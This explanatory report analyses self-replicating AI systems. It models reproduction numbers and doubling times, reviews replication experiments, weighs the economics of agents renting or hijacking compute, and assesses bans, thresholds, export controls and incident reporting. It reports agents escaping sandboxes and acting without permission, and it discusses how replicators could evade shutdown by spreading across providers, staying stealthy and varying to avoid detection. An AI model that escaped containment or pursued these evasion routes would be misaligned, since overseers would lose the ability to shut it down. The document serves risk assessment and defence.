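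As of October 2026, Anthropic knew of no "full rogue replicator", according to its report, which Saxton quotes. La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical in November.

Some real incidents have resembled parts of self-replication. According to Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba said in a December 2025 study that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. An agent that can earn money could pay for servers, which is one of the abilities RepliBench measures, but mining cryptocurrency doesn't require an agent to copy itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left footholds on other organizations' machines, but investigators found no sign that a model had copied itself there.

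The lack of a known case is better evidence against a large, fast outbreak than against a small, slow one. A replicator on TV boxes would look much like an ordinary botnet from outside, and most owners would notice nothing except perhaps slower video. Finding model weights on hijacked boxes would be a strong clue, but to confirm a case, investigators would also have to show that the model on one box had set up the next without an operator's help, since a criminal could install the same files by hand.

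## Estimating whether a self-replicating system would keep growing

A self-replicating system can make working copies and still die out, because owners unplug devices, defenders delete files and hosting companies close accounts. The population grows only if new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. Experiments have measured parts of the rate at which copies appear, but almost nothing about how quickly they disappear.

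### The reproduction number

Suppose each copy makes b working copies a day and a fraction m of all copies disappears each day. The average copy then lasts 1/m days and makes b/m new ones in that time, so the reproduction number is R = b/m. The population's growth rate is b − m per day. If that is positive, the population doubles about every 0.69/(b − m) days.

A hypothetical replicator that makes one new copy every three days and lasts ten days on average has a copying rate b of 0.33 per day and a removal rate m of 0.1 per day. R, which is b divided by m, is then about 3.3, and the population doubles in about three days. If defenders cut the average life to three days, R falls to 1 and growth stops.

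| Average life of a copy | R | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.7 | Halves every 4.2 days |
| 3 days | 1 | Stays level |
| 5 days | 1.7 | Doubles every 5.2 days |
| 10 days | 3.3 | Doubles every 3 days |
| 30 days | 10 | Doubles every 2.3 days |

An assessor needs both R and the doubling time. Copies that last 30 days instead of 10 have three times the R, but their population doubles less than a day sooner. The share of copying that defenders would have to prevent depends on R, and the time they have to do it depends on the doubling time.

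If defenders prevent a share c of all copying, R becomes R(1 − c). Growth stops if c is at least 1 − 1/R, which is 70 percent in the example. The required share would be a third if R were 1.5 and 90 percent if R were 10. The effects of partial measures multiply, so preventing half of the copying and cutting the average life from ten days to six would together bring R down to 1, though neither would do so alone.

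A single purge achieves much less. If defenders delete 90 percent of the copies but change neither b nor m, the population returns to its old size in ten days.

If defenders can hold R below 1, they don't have to disable every copy of a system that spreads by itself, because each remaining copy then makes fewer than one new copy on average. Air and colleagues write that defenders would have to disable every copy, which is too pessimistic in this case. If copies in the example lasted only two days, a population of 133,000 would shrink to about one in 71 days.

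Luck matters while the population is small. If copying and removal happen at random but at constant average rates, a line that starts from one copy dies out with probability 1/R, or 30 percent in the example. If R were 1.2, the probability would be 83 percent. One failed outbreak is therefore poor evidence that R is below 1, and a criminal can make extinction less likely by launching ten copies instead of one.

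### When suitable machines run out

So far the replicator has had unlimited targets. Suppose instead that there are K places where a copy could run, and copies occupy N of them. If each copy picks targets at random, only a share 1 − N/K of its attempts reach a free place, so it makes b(1 − N/K) new copies a day. Growth stops when this rate equals m, which happens at N = K(1 − 1/R).

With 100,000 places and an R of 3.3, the population settles near 70,000. At that size, 70 percent of copying attempts hit a place that another copy already occupies, which has the same effect as defenders blocking 70 percent of attempts.

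The early stages are easy to miss. Starting from one copy, this population would grow to about 1,100 copies after 30 days and 35,000 after 48. A defender who measured it on day 30 would see less than 2 percent of its eventual size.

This formula assumes that a cleaned machine can be hijacked again, as a television box that gets no updates could be. If owners instead repair or discard hijacked machines, K shrinks and the population eventually runs out of machines to hijack.

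For a frontier model, K may be very small. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would need about 12 H100 chips working together. If only 100 such groups were open to attack, an R of 3.3 would produce about 70 copies. That low count wouldn't make them harmless, because they would occupy 840 H100s.

### Why R may change with the number of agents

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses the same balance of additions and losses but allows for agents helping one another. An agent counts as a new member only if it can help add others, and a controller and its helpers count as one member. Members can join through stolen accounts, hijacked computers or the recruitment of agents already running.

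In their model, N agents work together on each attempt to add members. The attempt succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^−β

where p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents and β measures how much extra agents help. Without cooperation, the success rate would be the same at every size, and so would R.

Their example starts with 16 agents that succeed 10 percent of the time but need to succeed 20 percent of the time to replace their losses. R is therefore 0.5, and a laboratory that tested this group would see it shrink. With β at 0.035, growth begins at 463 agents. At 10,000 agents, R would be about 1.4, even though no individual agent had become more capable. Doubling β would lower the threshold to 86 agents.

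Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on hacking-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. They want developers to increase group sizes gradually and measure how success changes. The numbers in their example are illustrative, and they don't claim any current population is near such a threshold.

The model also assumes that larger groups lose members at the same rate as smaller ones. That seems doubtful, since hundreds of agents attacking a company are easier to notice than one. If losses grow faster with group size than the benefits of cooperation do, the threshold disappears. But the warning about testing still applies, because a developer can't learn how these effects compare by watching 16 agents.

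A population can also persist with R below 1 if new members keep entering it from outside. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes coding agents that are allowed to copy themselves for large tasks. A few copies start others outside the permitted environment, and monitoring removes these fast enough that each leaves less than one successor on average. The number of unauthorized copies can still rise if the authorized population keeps growing and producing them.

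Suppose escaped copies of the commercial autonomous agent each make one successor every three days and last two days. Ten new escapes a day would keep about 60 copies in existence. If the vendor's sales doubled, and escapes doubled with them, the number of copies would double too. An investigator who saw the rise might wrongly conclude that the agents had begun to sustain themselves, when stopping the escapes would be enough to make them die out.

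### Palisade's 13,000 copies

Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues work, built a public simulator based on its replication experiments. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus made 13,000 copies of itself in 12 hours in this simulator.

A short calculation gives the same result. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments, so a typical cycle might last 45 minutes, which allows 16 cycles in 12 hours. If each copy replicates successfully 81 percent of the time, the population multiplies by 1.81 every cycle and by 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,000, over the 12 hours.

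The result depends heavily on the cycle length. A 60-minute cycle would produce about 1,200 copies after 12 hours, and a 30-minute cycle about 1.5 million. Detection hardly matters over such a short period, since companies take a median of ten days to notice an intrusion.

A more serious problem is that 81 percent was Claude's rate when installing Qwen, while the larger Qwen model's rate was 19 percent. If one Claude agent kept installing Qwen, and each Qwen copy then spread at Qwen's rate, there would be about 65 copies after 12 hours. The 13,000 figure therefore applies to a future open-weight model that is as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at this task and small enough to run on the same servers.

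Assuming unlimited targets is just as unrealistic. Each copy of the larger Qwen model ran on two H100 chips, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000. Another 12 hours of growth at the same rate would produce 176 million copies, far more than the world's supply of H100s could run.

If such a population existed, it could attack thousands of companies at once or run fraud on a large scale. Its hardware would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour to rent, based on the price Air and colleagues give of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. The population would also be hard to hide, because companies that own such expensive chips usually notice when their own work slows down.

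### Anthropic's 133,000 copies

Anthropic's projection concerns much weaker hardware. The Czech site Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic estimated that a fleet modeled on the Kimwolf botnet, with two million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies, since each copy occupied 15 devices in Anthropic's experiment. Together, the devices would have at most about the computing power of 40 H100s.

This is an estimate of capacity, not a prediction that a replicator would reach that size. It also assumes that every device is suitable and always available. According to Krebs on Security, the security company Synthient found that two-thirds of Kimwolf's devices were Android TV boxes. Those boxes alone would have room for about 89,000 copies. If each box were online 95 percent of the time and there were no spares, only about 41,000 copies would be working at any moment.

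At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second, one copy could write about 34,000 tokens a day, or 25,000 words. All 133,000 copies together could write 4.5 billion tokens a day, enough for 11 million messages of 300 words. They could run a large fraud campaign, but they couldn't easily combine into one fast and capable system, because home internet connections are too slow. Any tokens a copy used for fraud would be unavailable for spreading.

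#### How fast such a population could grow

Accounts differ slightly on how fast Anthropic expects a self-replicating system to grow. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article, quotes the company's phrase "doubling time of days", while Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives a doubling time of roughly one day. Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or about 17 days if each doubling takes one day and 51 days if each takes three.

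Installation times suggest that one day is too short an estimate for a replication attempt. Centrum.cz reports that getting the smaller model running took 28 to 51 hours, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. If an attempt takes T days and succeeds with probability s, a copy makes s/T new copies a day. R is therefore above 1 only if copies last longer than T/s days.

The smaller model's success rate at installation started at 45 percent, so its copies would have to last between 2.6 and 4.7 days. The rate rose to 84 percent after copies passed on notes, and 1.4 to 2.5 days would then be enough. Both ranges leave out the time and failures involved in breaking in and sending the files, so copies would actually have to last longer. A television box may stay plugged in for months, so the requirement is less demanding than it sounds.

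The replicator could be slower than ordinary malware and still keep growing, as The Korea Times reports. But a criminal could take over devices with conventional software, which once rebuilt the Kimwolf botnet to two million devices in a couple of days, and install the model afterwards. In that case, R for the model alone would be a poor guide to how quickly the botnet could grow.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

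A replicator could rent computers instead of hijacking them. In 2024, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, described a broader danger called "rogue replication", which Air and colleagues summarize as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

For a population of AI agents to support itself on rented servers, an agent would first have to obtain a model that its developer no longer controls. It would then have to earn money, persuade a hosting company to accept it as a customer, and install a working copy there. It would also have to keep paying for its own server while the new copy started earning. The copies would need separate accounts and payment methods, or one investigation could expose them all.

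The models that Black and colleagues tested in 2025 were better at obtaining computing power than at keeping it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that would take weeks, while GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents would reach 40-hour tasks around the end of 2026 and 80-hour tasks in the spring of 2027. Even then, a 50% success rate would be too low for an agent that has to pay rent every week, unless it could afford many failures.

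AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies as models' measured ability to replicate has grown. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases.

#### What a copy would have to earn

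Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, an older chip that can run the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. At $1.50 an hour, running one copy costs $36 a day. A copy that earns $36 a day can cover its own rent but can't pay for another copy.

Suppose that rent for each copy is $36 a day, that starting a new copy costs $250 in fees and lost deposits, and that hosting companies shut copies down after ten days on average. The average number of new copies that each copy can fund before it is shut down is R = (w − c)/(Fm), where w is daily income, c is daily rent, F is the cost of starting a copy and m is the daily shutdown rate, here 0.1. R reaches 1 at an income of $61 a day, which covers the rent and leaves $25 a day to save for a replacement. At an income of $100 a day, R would be about 2.6 and the population would double every four or five days.

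The larger Qwen model, running on two H100s at a combined $6.50 an hour, has a threshold of $181 a day by the same calculation. The start-up costs and the ten-day life are invented, but the example shows why covering the rent isn't enough. Earlier shutdowns raise the required income even if rental prices stay the same. If copies lasted two days, the A100 version would need $161 a day.

#### Could it earn that much?

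TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a worm that covers its costs by selling its model's output through a freelancing site. But an honest company can rent the same chip, run the same model and offer customers a contract, and it doesn't need false identities or replacements for accounts that hosting companies close. Competition from such companies would push the price of the work down toward the cost of renting the chip, leaving the replicator without the surplus it needs to grow.

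A replicator could avoid that competition by stealing its computing or by committing crimes that honest companies won't. Stolen computing doesn't help much if it comes from television boxes. At $2.50 to $4 an hour for each H100, the work of Anthropic's whole hypothetical fleet would be worth $2,400 to $3,840 a day, or two or three cents for each of the 133,000 copies.

The boxes' internet connections are worth more than their computing power. A botnet of Kimwolf's size might earn $600,000 a month from bandwidth before resellers take their share, or 15 cents a day for every 15 boxes. That monthly income could rent about 200 to 330 H100s, with five to eight times the computing power of the boxes. An assessor who considers only the computing power of hijacked devices could therefore underestimate what their operator could afford.

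A replicator that made money through crime would compete with human criminals, who can use the same open-weight models and already have customers and ways to launder money. It might accept lower profits because it has no living expenses, but it would still need enough money to replace the copies it lost.

#### Whether renting or buying would expose it

A hosting company has a customer's payment details and can switch off the machine. Buying chips is even riskier than renting, because somebody has to receive them, connect them and pay for the electricity. Police can also seize a few dozen chips in a warehouse.

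An agent could spread its copies across many providers or pay people to act for it. Palisade's chain of copies ran on servers from three companies in four countries, which shows that software can move between providers without much difficulty. But Palisade had rented the servers itself, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could pass identity checks or keep an account after a complaint.

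The risk of being discovered probably limits a large population more than a small one. Ten copies under ten names could look like ordinary customers, but ten thousand would need thousands of accounts and a steady flow of payments, and a pattern linking a few accounts could lead investigators to the rest. The formula for R treats shutdowns as independent, so it doesn't account for the risk that one discovery would close hundreds of accounts at once.

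### Replicators that use a company's model

An API-based replicator leaves the model on a company's servers, so it can use a frontier model that would never fit on a hijacked device. Its growth is limited by the number of accounts through which it can query the model.

TechRadar reports that Anthropic expects such a system to steal people's credentials for commercial AI services. K in the formula is then the number of usable accounts. If a stolen account works for 10 days and a copy takes 20 days to find another, R is 0.5, no matter how quickly the copy can duplicate its files. If it finds one every 4 days, R is 2.5.

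Victims may not notice until they receive a bill. The company that hosts the model is more likely to notice earlier, because it can see the requests from every account. If it recognizes the replicator's instructions, it can close all the accounts sending them in an hour.

Using several providers would reduce this risk. If copies were evenly divided among three companies and one cut them off, two-thirds would survive and could grow again. Open-weight models are harder to cut off because any hosting company can offer them. A replicator that used GLM-5.2 could switch hosts without changing its model, so every host would have to refuse it to cut it off.

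The important figures for assessing the commercial autonomous agent are how many other accounts a typical copy could reach and how long the vendor takes to close an account. The number of reachable accounts depends on how many passwords and keys customers leave where the agent can read them. The vendor can measure the closing time in a drill.

### Would copies vary and compete?

Exact copies of a model's weights don't differ, so natural selection can't act on them. But copies can also pass on notes, code and instructions, which they can change while running.

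Digital Trends compares this with the biologist Lamarck's theory that animals passed on traits they acquired during their lives. In Anthropic's test, the small model reached its 84 percent success rate by the fifth generation. According to Centrum.cz, the rates after the first generation ranged from 61 to 84 percent, so the improvement may have varied from case to case.

Inherited notes could make a declining population start to grow. If R were 0.6 at a success rate of 45 percent, it would be about 1.1 at 84 percent, with nothing else changed. The copies would have to survive long enough to pass on what they learned, which is much more likely with 100 initial copies than with one.

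Selection would begin if some versions left more successors than others. It differs from learning from notes, which could improve every copy together. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has instructions that let it make a successor every 2.5 days instead of every three, and copies of both versions last ten days. While targets are plentiful, the faster version would make up half the population after about 104 days.

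A criminal might launch a replicator that divides its time between spreading and selling bandwidth. A version that stopped selling and only spread would make more copies of itself, so the criminal's income could fall as the population grew, without anyone intending it.

Defenders could also change which versions survive. Cadotte compares this with antibiotics, which can kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause later infections. If a security tool recognizes a replicator by one file name, versions that use another name will become more common.

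Replicators might also change their weights. In a minority of successful runs, the agents in Palisade's experiment downloaded the model from a public site without being told to, instead of copying it from the first machine. They chose the same model, but an agent that can do this could also install a newer, better one. That would change the replicator more than any improvement in its notes, and it would depend on which models developers had published since its launch.

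There is still no evidence that selection among self-replicating AI systems has happened outside a model. Cadotte writes that researchers would have to show that inherited differences affect which lines leave descendants. Copies could inherit mistakes as easily as improvements, and a small AI model that misreads its predecessor's notes may pass on worse notes.

### Speed and concealment

A copy that spreads quickly is also easier to notice. TechRadar reports that Anthropic sees this trade-off between speed and stealth as an advantage for defenders, who could look for files of several gigabytes arriving on a device or for traffic between machines that don't normally communicate. A compressed model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes. A home connection could upload it in an hour at 10 megabits a second, but would need more than four days at 1 percent of that speed.

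An invented example shows how the trade-off affects R. Suppose a copy that never spreads lasts 20 days, and a copy's added risk of removal rises with the square of its copying rate, b, so that its removal rate is m = 0.05 + 0.5b².

| New copies a day | Average life | R | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 days | 1.8 | 15 days |
| 0.3 | 11 days | 3.2 | 3.4 days |
| 1 | 1.8 days | 1.8 | 1.5 days |
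| 2 | 12 hours | just under 1 | Shrinks |

The population that makes one copy a day grows fastest, but defenders could stop it by preventing 45 percent of its copying. They would have to prevent 68 percent for the population that makes 0.3 copies a day. The population that causes the most alarm in the first week may therefore be easier to eliminate than a slower-growing one.

If both versions competed for the same devices, the faster one would lead while free devices were plentiful. Once they became scarce, the version with the higher R would gradually replace it, because it could sustain itself with fewer successful attempts. Defenders who measured only the early outbreak would prepare for a noisier and less persistent replicator than the one they would eventually face.

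## Testing proposed controls against each route of spread

Preventing half of a replicator's copying would end an outbreak with a reproduction number of 1.5, but one with a reproduction number of 3 would keep growing. The same measure would not stop a rival company from training its own model. An assessor can compare very different controls by asking five questions about each.

1. Which route does it act on? Closing a customer's account stops that customer's agent, but it doesn't affect anyone who has the weights.
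2. Who has to comply? A government can supervise a few chip makers more easily than the owners of two million television boxes.
3. How large a cut does it need to make? Defenders can stop a replicator by preventing a certain share of its copying. A rule against publishing one dangerous model has to work every time, and a limit on chips may only need to cause a delay.
4. Does it still work once copies are out?
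5. What does it cost legitimate users?

### Bans on self-replication

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a list of "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and gave self-replication as an example. Neither statement is legally binding.

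Few legitimate businesses need an AI system that spreads by itself, so a ban would do little harm to legitimate business. Governments might agree on a ban more easily than on limits on a profitable technology. A ban would also let a regulator stop a reckless experiment before it caused damage.

It is hard to define what a ban should cover. The Beijing wording concerns what a system is able to do. Read literally, it covers a model anyone can already download, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that copied itself across three servers in Palisade's experiment. A ban on the act of copying would also be too broad, because cloud software routinely starts and deletes copies of programs. In the load test by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the trials with copying stopped at the number of copies the task needed.

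A ban can't depend only on whether a human approved the copying, since a criminal who launches a worm approves of every copy it makes. A workable ban could instead cover a system whose copies can make further copies, if those copies run on machines the operator has no right to use or exceed a limit the operator has set. This would allow an agent to scale a web service to three copies under a limit of ten, but prohibit a worm that spreads through other people's television boxes. The law would also have to require operators to set a limit, or careless ones could avoid the ban by not setting one.

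Even a well-written ban would do little to deter criminals. Breaking into other people's computers is already illegal, and American courts convicted Robert Morris for his worm more than 30 years ago. If the police rarely catch botnet operators, making replicators illegal too adds little to the expected penalty. The ban would mostly affect companies and researchers, who might otherwise release a replicator by accident.

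#### Proposals in China and the United States

A Chinese government framework from September 2024 warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A 2025 version added the principle of "preventing loss of control". None of the Chinese measures in the article prohibits self-replication.

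In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning the export of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026). That could cover the software behind an adaptive worm, but an export ban wouldn't stop anyone from building such a worm, in China or elsewhere.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid AI that surpasses humans in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department sets safety rules.

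A small replicator could fall well below that limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 9 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models, would need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The department could lower the limit, but a lower limit would also cover many harmless models.

In the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would ban traits its own sponsors say AI already in use has. The Beijing wording has the same problem. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled. A company could obey that order on its own servers, but nobody could carry it out on two million hijacked devices.

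Both versions of the bill are still in committee. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna has planned another bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, which makes some kind of AI law more likely. But an executive order from the Trump administration rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

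Companies that sell hosted models would lose almost nothing by supporting a narrow ban on replication, since none of them sells a replicator, but they would lose far more under a broad ban on advanced AI. Their critics suspect they want rules somewhere between the two. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that powerful figures in the White House and Silicon Valley have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to win rules that would protect them from smaller rivals.

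### Company capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a company's promise to strengthen its safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. The promise can delay that company's products or improve the protection of its weights, but it has no effect on rivals or on weights that are already public.

Anthropic's 2023 policy made replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the company reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in February 2026, as Air and colleagues describe. In 2025, OpenAI similarly moved replication to a list of risks that it studies but that don't delay a release. Its framework fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible.

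METR, which ran some of the earliest replication tests on frontier models, has also shifted its attention, mainly to how long a task AI agents can complete and how well they can do AI research. There is a reasonable case for these priorities. A hosted model can't replicate in full unless its weights get out, so a company can reduce the risk by guarding the weights. A model that could hack at an expert level or speed up AI research would also be dangerous without ever copying itself. If tests for those abilities lead to strong safeguards earlier, a separate replication threshold may add nothing.

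But Palisade's results give reason to doubt that other tests are a good substitute. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took control of the target in every run they didn't refuse, so a test of hacking alone could not have measured any further improvement. A company that relied on such a test could have missed Opus 4.6's much higher success rate at the whole task. Anthropic removed replication from its thresholds the same month it released Opus 4.6.

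A similar objection applies to OpenAI's reasoning. Replication is hard to measure and may not be the most urgent danger, but copies that no company can switch off fit the description "impossible to undo" better than most risks do.

Eight months after Anthropic dropped the threshold, its own researchers warned that small replicators might soon be possible. The old threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the models in that warning are open-weight models from other developers. It would matter more for a commercial agent with access to passwords and servers. Without burdening their customers, Anthropic and OpenAI could resume publishing the result of a complete replication test for each major model, even if a high score didn't automatically stop a release.

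The companies write these thresholds themselves, and each trigger they remove gives them one less reason to delay a product. Their arguments for removing a trigger may still be right, but an outside tester has less reason to favor the answer that avoids a delay.

### Testing or restricting open-weight release

Limits on publishing weights directly affect copying, and indirectly affect every self-replicating system that carries its own model. The main argument for them is that a developer can't recall weights it has published.

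*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organization GovAI, asked experts and forecasters what would happen if frontier AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The group was small and the estimates are very uncertain. The experts also disagreed about which release policies would reduce the risk most, so the survey supports testing whether AI gives attackers this ability more clearly than it supports any particular restriction.

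A restriction on publishing such a model would work only if every developer able to train one complied. Suppose ten developers could publish one this year, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 35 percent. A restriction in one country would mostly delay publication, and it would stop working altogether once anyone published the model.

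#### Openness and the concentration of power

Opponents of restrictions fear that a few companies and governments would decide who may use the most capable AI. A hospital, a university or a small country could then lose access for political or commercial reasons, as Fable 5's foreign users did in June 2026. Mandatory testing could have a similar effect if only large companies can afford it, or if those companies help write the tests. Chinese developers also argue that security teams can inspect and modify open models for defense.

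These objections are strong against a general size limit but weaker against a test for one dangerous ability, such as whether a model would be the first to raise a small replicator's reproduction number above 1. Most models would pass such a test and remain free to download. A public body could pay for the test so that small developers aren't at a disadvantage, and researchers could use hosted access to study the few models that failed. Choosing who sets the passing mark would still be political, and whoever set it would have power over what others may publish.

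#### What China's draft would restrict

China's draft export rules would be the first major restriction on weights from a country whose companies publish so many of them. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporting a model's core technology would require a license if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold, and only four had reached the parameter threshold by October. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would cover models that met the parameter or ranking threshold only if developers had trained them on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger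 national security or public safety.

The draft would still allow most open releases. Developers who publish their weights could get an automatic license, and weights that are already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule takes effect. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register them with the government, which will show officials what companies are sending abroad.

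The rule is poorly targeted for controlling small replicators. A model with 9 billion parameters is more than 200 times smaller than the size threshold, so it would be covered only if it ranked in the top ten on some measure.

In the United States, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a proposed law called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* in December 2026. It would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy certain dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The draft has no legal force.

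Both sides of this debate have money at stake. American companies that keep their weights private would gain customers if rivals had to stop publishing theirs. Chinese companies have given up revenue by publishing their weights, but ChinaTalk credits the practice with winning them trust, brand recognition and users around the world.

### Chip export controls and identity checks

Chip controls mainly slow independent rebuilding. A frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies make them. A government can therefore limit who trains the largest models by supervising a small number of sales. Chip controls also help after a theft, because someone with a stolen frontier model still needs hardware to run it. An expert quoted by Live Science thinks a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently self-replicate because it needs so many resources.

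Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes such limits as a way to buy time. The delay depends on how fast training costs fall. If export controls make computing five times as expensive for a developer and efficiency triples each year, the controls delay that developer by ln(5) ÷ ln(3) years, or about 18 months. If efficiency rises sixteenfold a year, the delay is only seven months.

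China's experience suggests that the policy works but has limits. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Chinese developers still have less computing power than American ones. Yet their best models trail the frontier by only months, partly because developers can use better methods and learn from other companies' models.

Chip controls can hinder training without stopping every chip, but they would have to stop nearly all of them to prevent people from running a model. Suppose smugglers try to move 100,000 chips and the authorities intercept 90 percent. The remaining 10,000 would be too few for the largest training runs, especially if scattered among many buyers, but enough to run more than 800 copies of GLM-5.3 at 12 chips each.

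#### Where the American rules stand

American policy has changed direction several times. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

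Developers can also rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. On November 16, the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centers. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lawmakers from both parties want to add stricter limits to the annual defense bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

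Identity checks by cloud companies would extend this control to smaller customers. They could expose a replicator that rents servers under false names, or a criminal who wants to run a stolen model for an afternoon. But the sums are small, and a cloud company that investigated every customer spending $36 an hour would annoy thousands of students and start-ups to find one criminal. That criminal could also avoid detection by using someone else's identity or a less careful provider. Checks would work better if providers shared warnings about linked accounts, though customers would lose some privacy.

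None of this affects a replicator running on household devices, because any export rule that covered machines as weak as a $55 television box would also cover most consumer electronics.

Nvidia earns money from each chip it sells, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying for the H200 decision. The company has recently required some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, as Congress considers stricter rules. American AI developers, by contrast, benefit from a shortage of chips in China because it weakens their competitors. Anthropic, one of the strongest supporters of the controls, competes directly with Chinese models.

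### Containment, weight security and incident reports

Containment rules act earlier than most other controls because they aim to keep a system from escaping. They would apply to the companies and institutes that test dangerous models, which are few enough to inspect. Better isolation would have prevented many of the accidents of 2026 with little effect on ordinary customers. But containment has to work in nearly every test, and it doesn't help once someone else has the weights.

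The Straits Times reports another failure in August 2026, when Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. Even if a developer of open models contains them well in its own laboratory, it can't make later users run them in a sandbox.

China is moving toward technical requirements for agents. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final decision. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from a major standards body that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that standard setters published draft safety requirements in July for how agents interact with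 one another and with outside tools.

A mandatory national standard is also being prepared. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Outlook India, in *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, that it would be the world's first of its kind. If the final standard limits how many copies an agent may start, it could do more to prevent accidental replication than a general ban, because inspectors could check the limit before anything went wrong.

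#### European and American law

The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among the risks that regulators should consider. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights elsewhere. The code's duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them.

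California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The law would therefore not require a developer to report that a thief had quietly copied a frontier model, although the theft could make later harm possible. The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted either, since nobody was hurt.

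New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The difference matters if a system is already spreading. These are the increases in a population that doubles every three days:

| Rule | Time to report | Growth by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 3.2 times |
| California, without imminent danger to life | 15 days | 32 times |
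| New York | 72 hours | 2 times |

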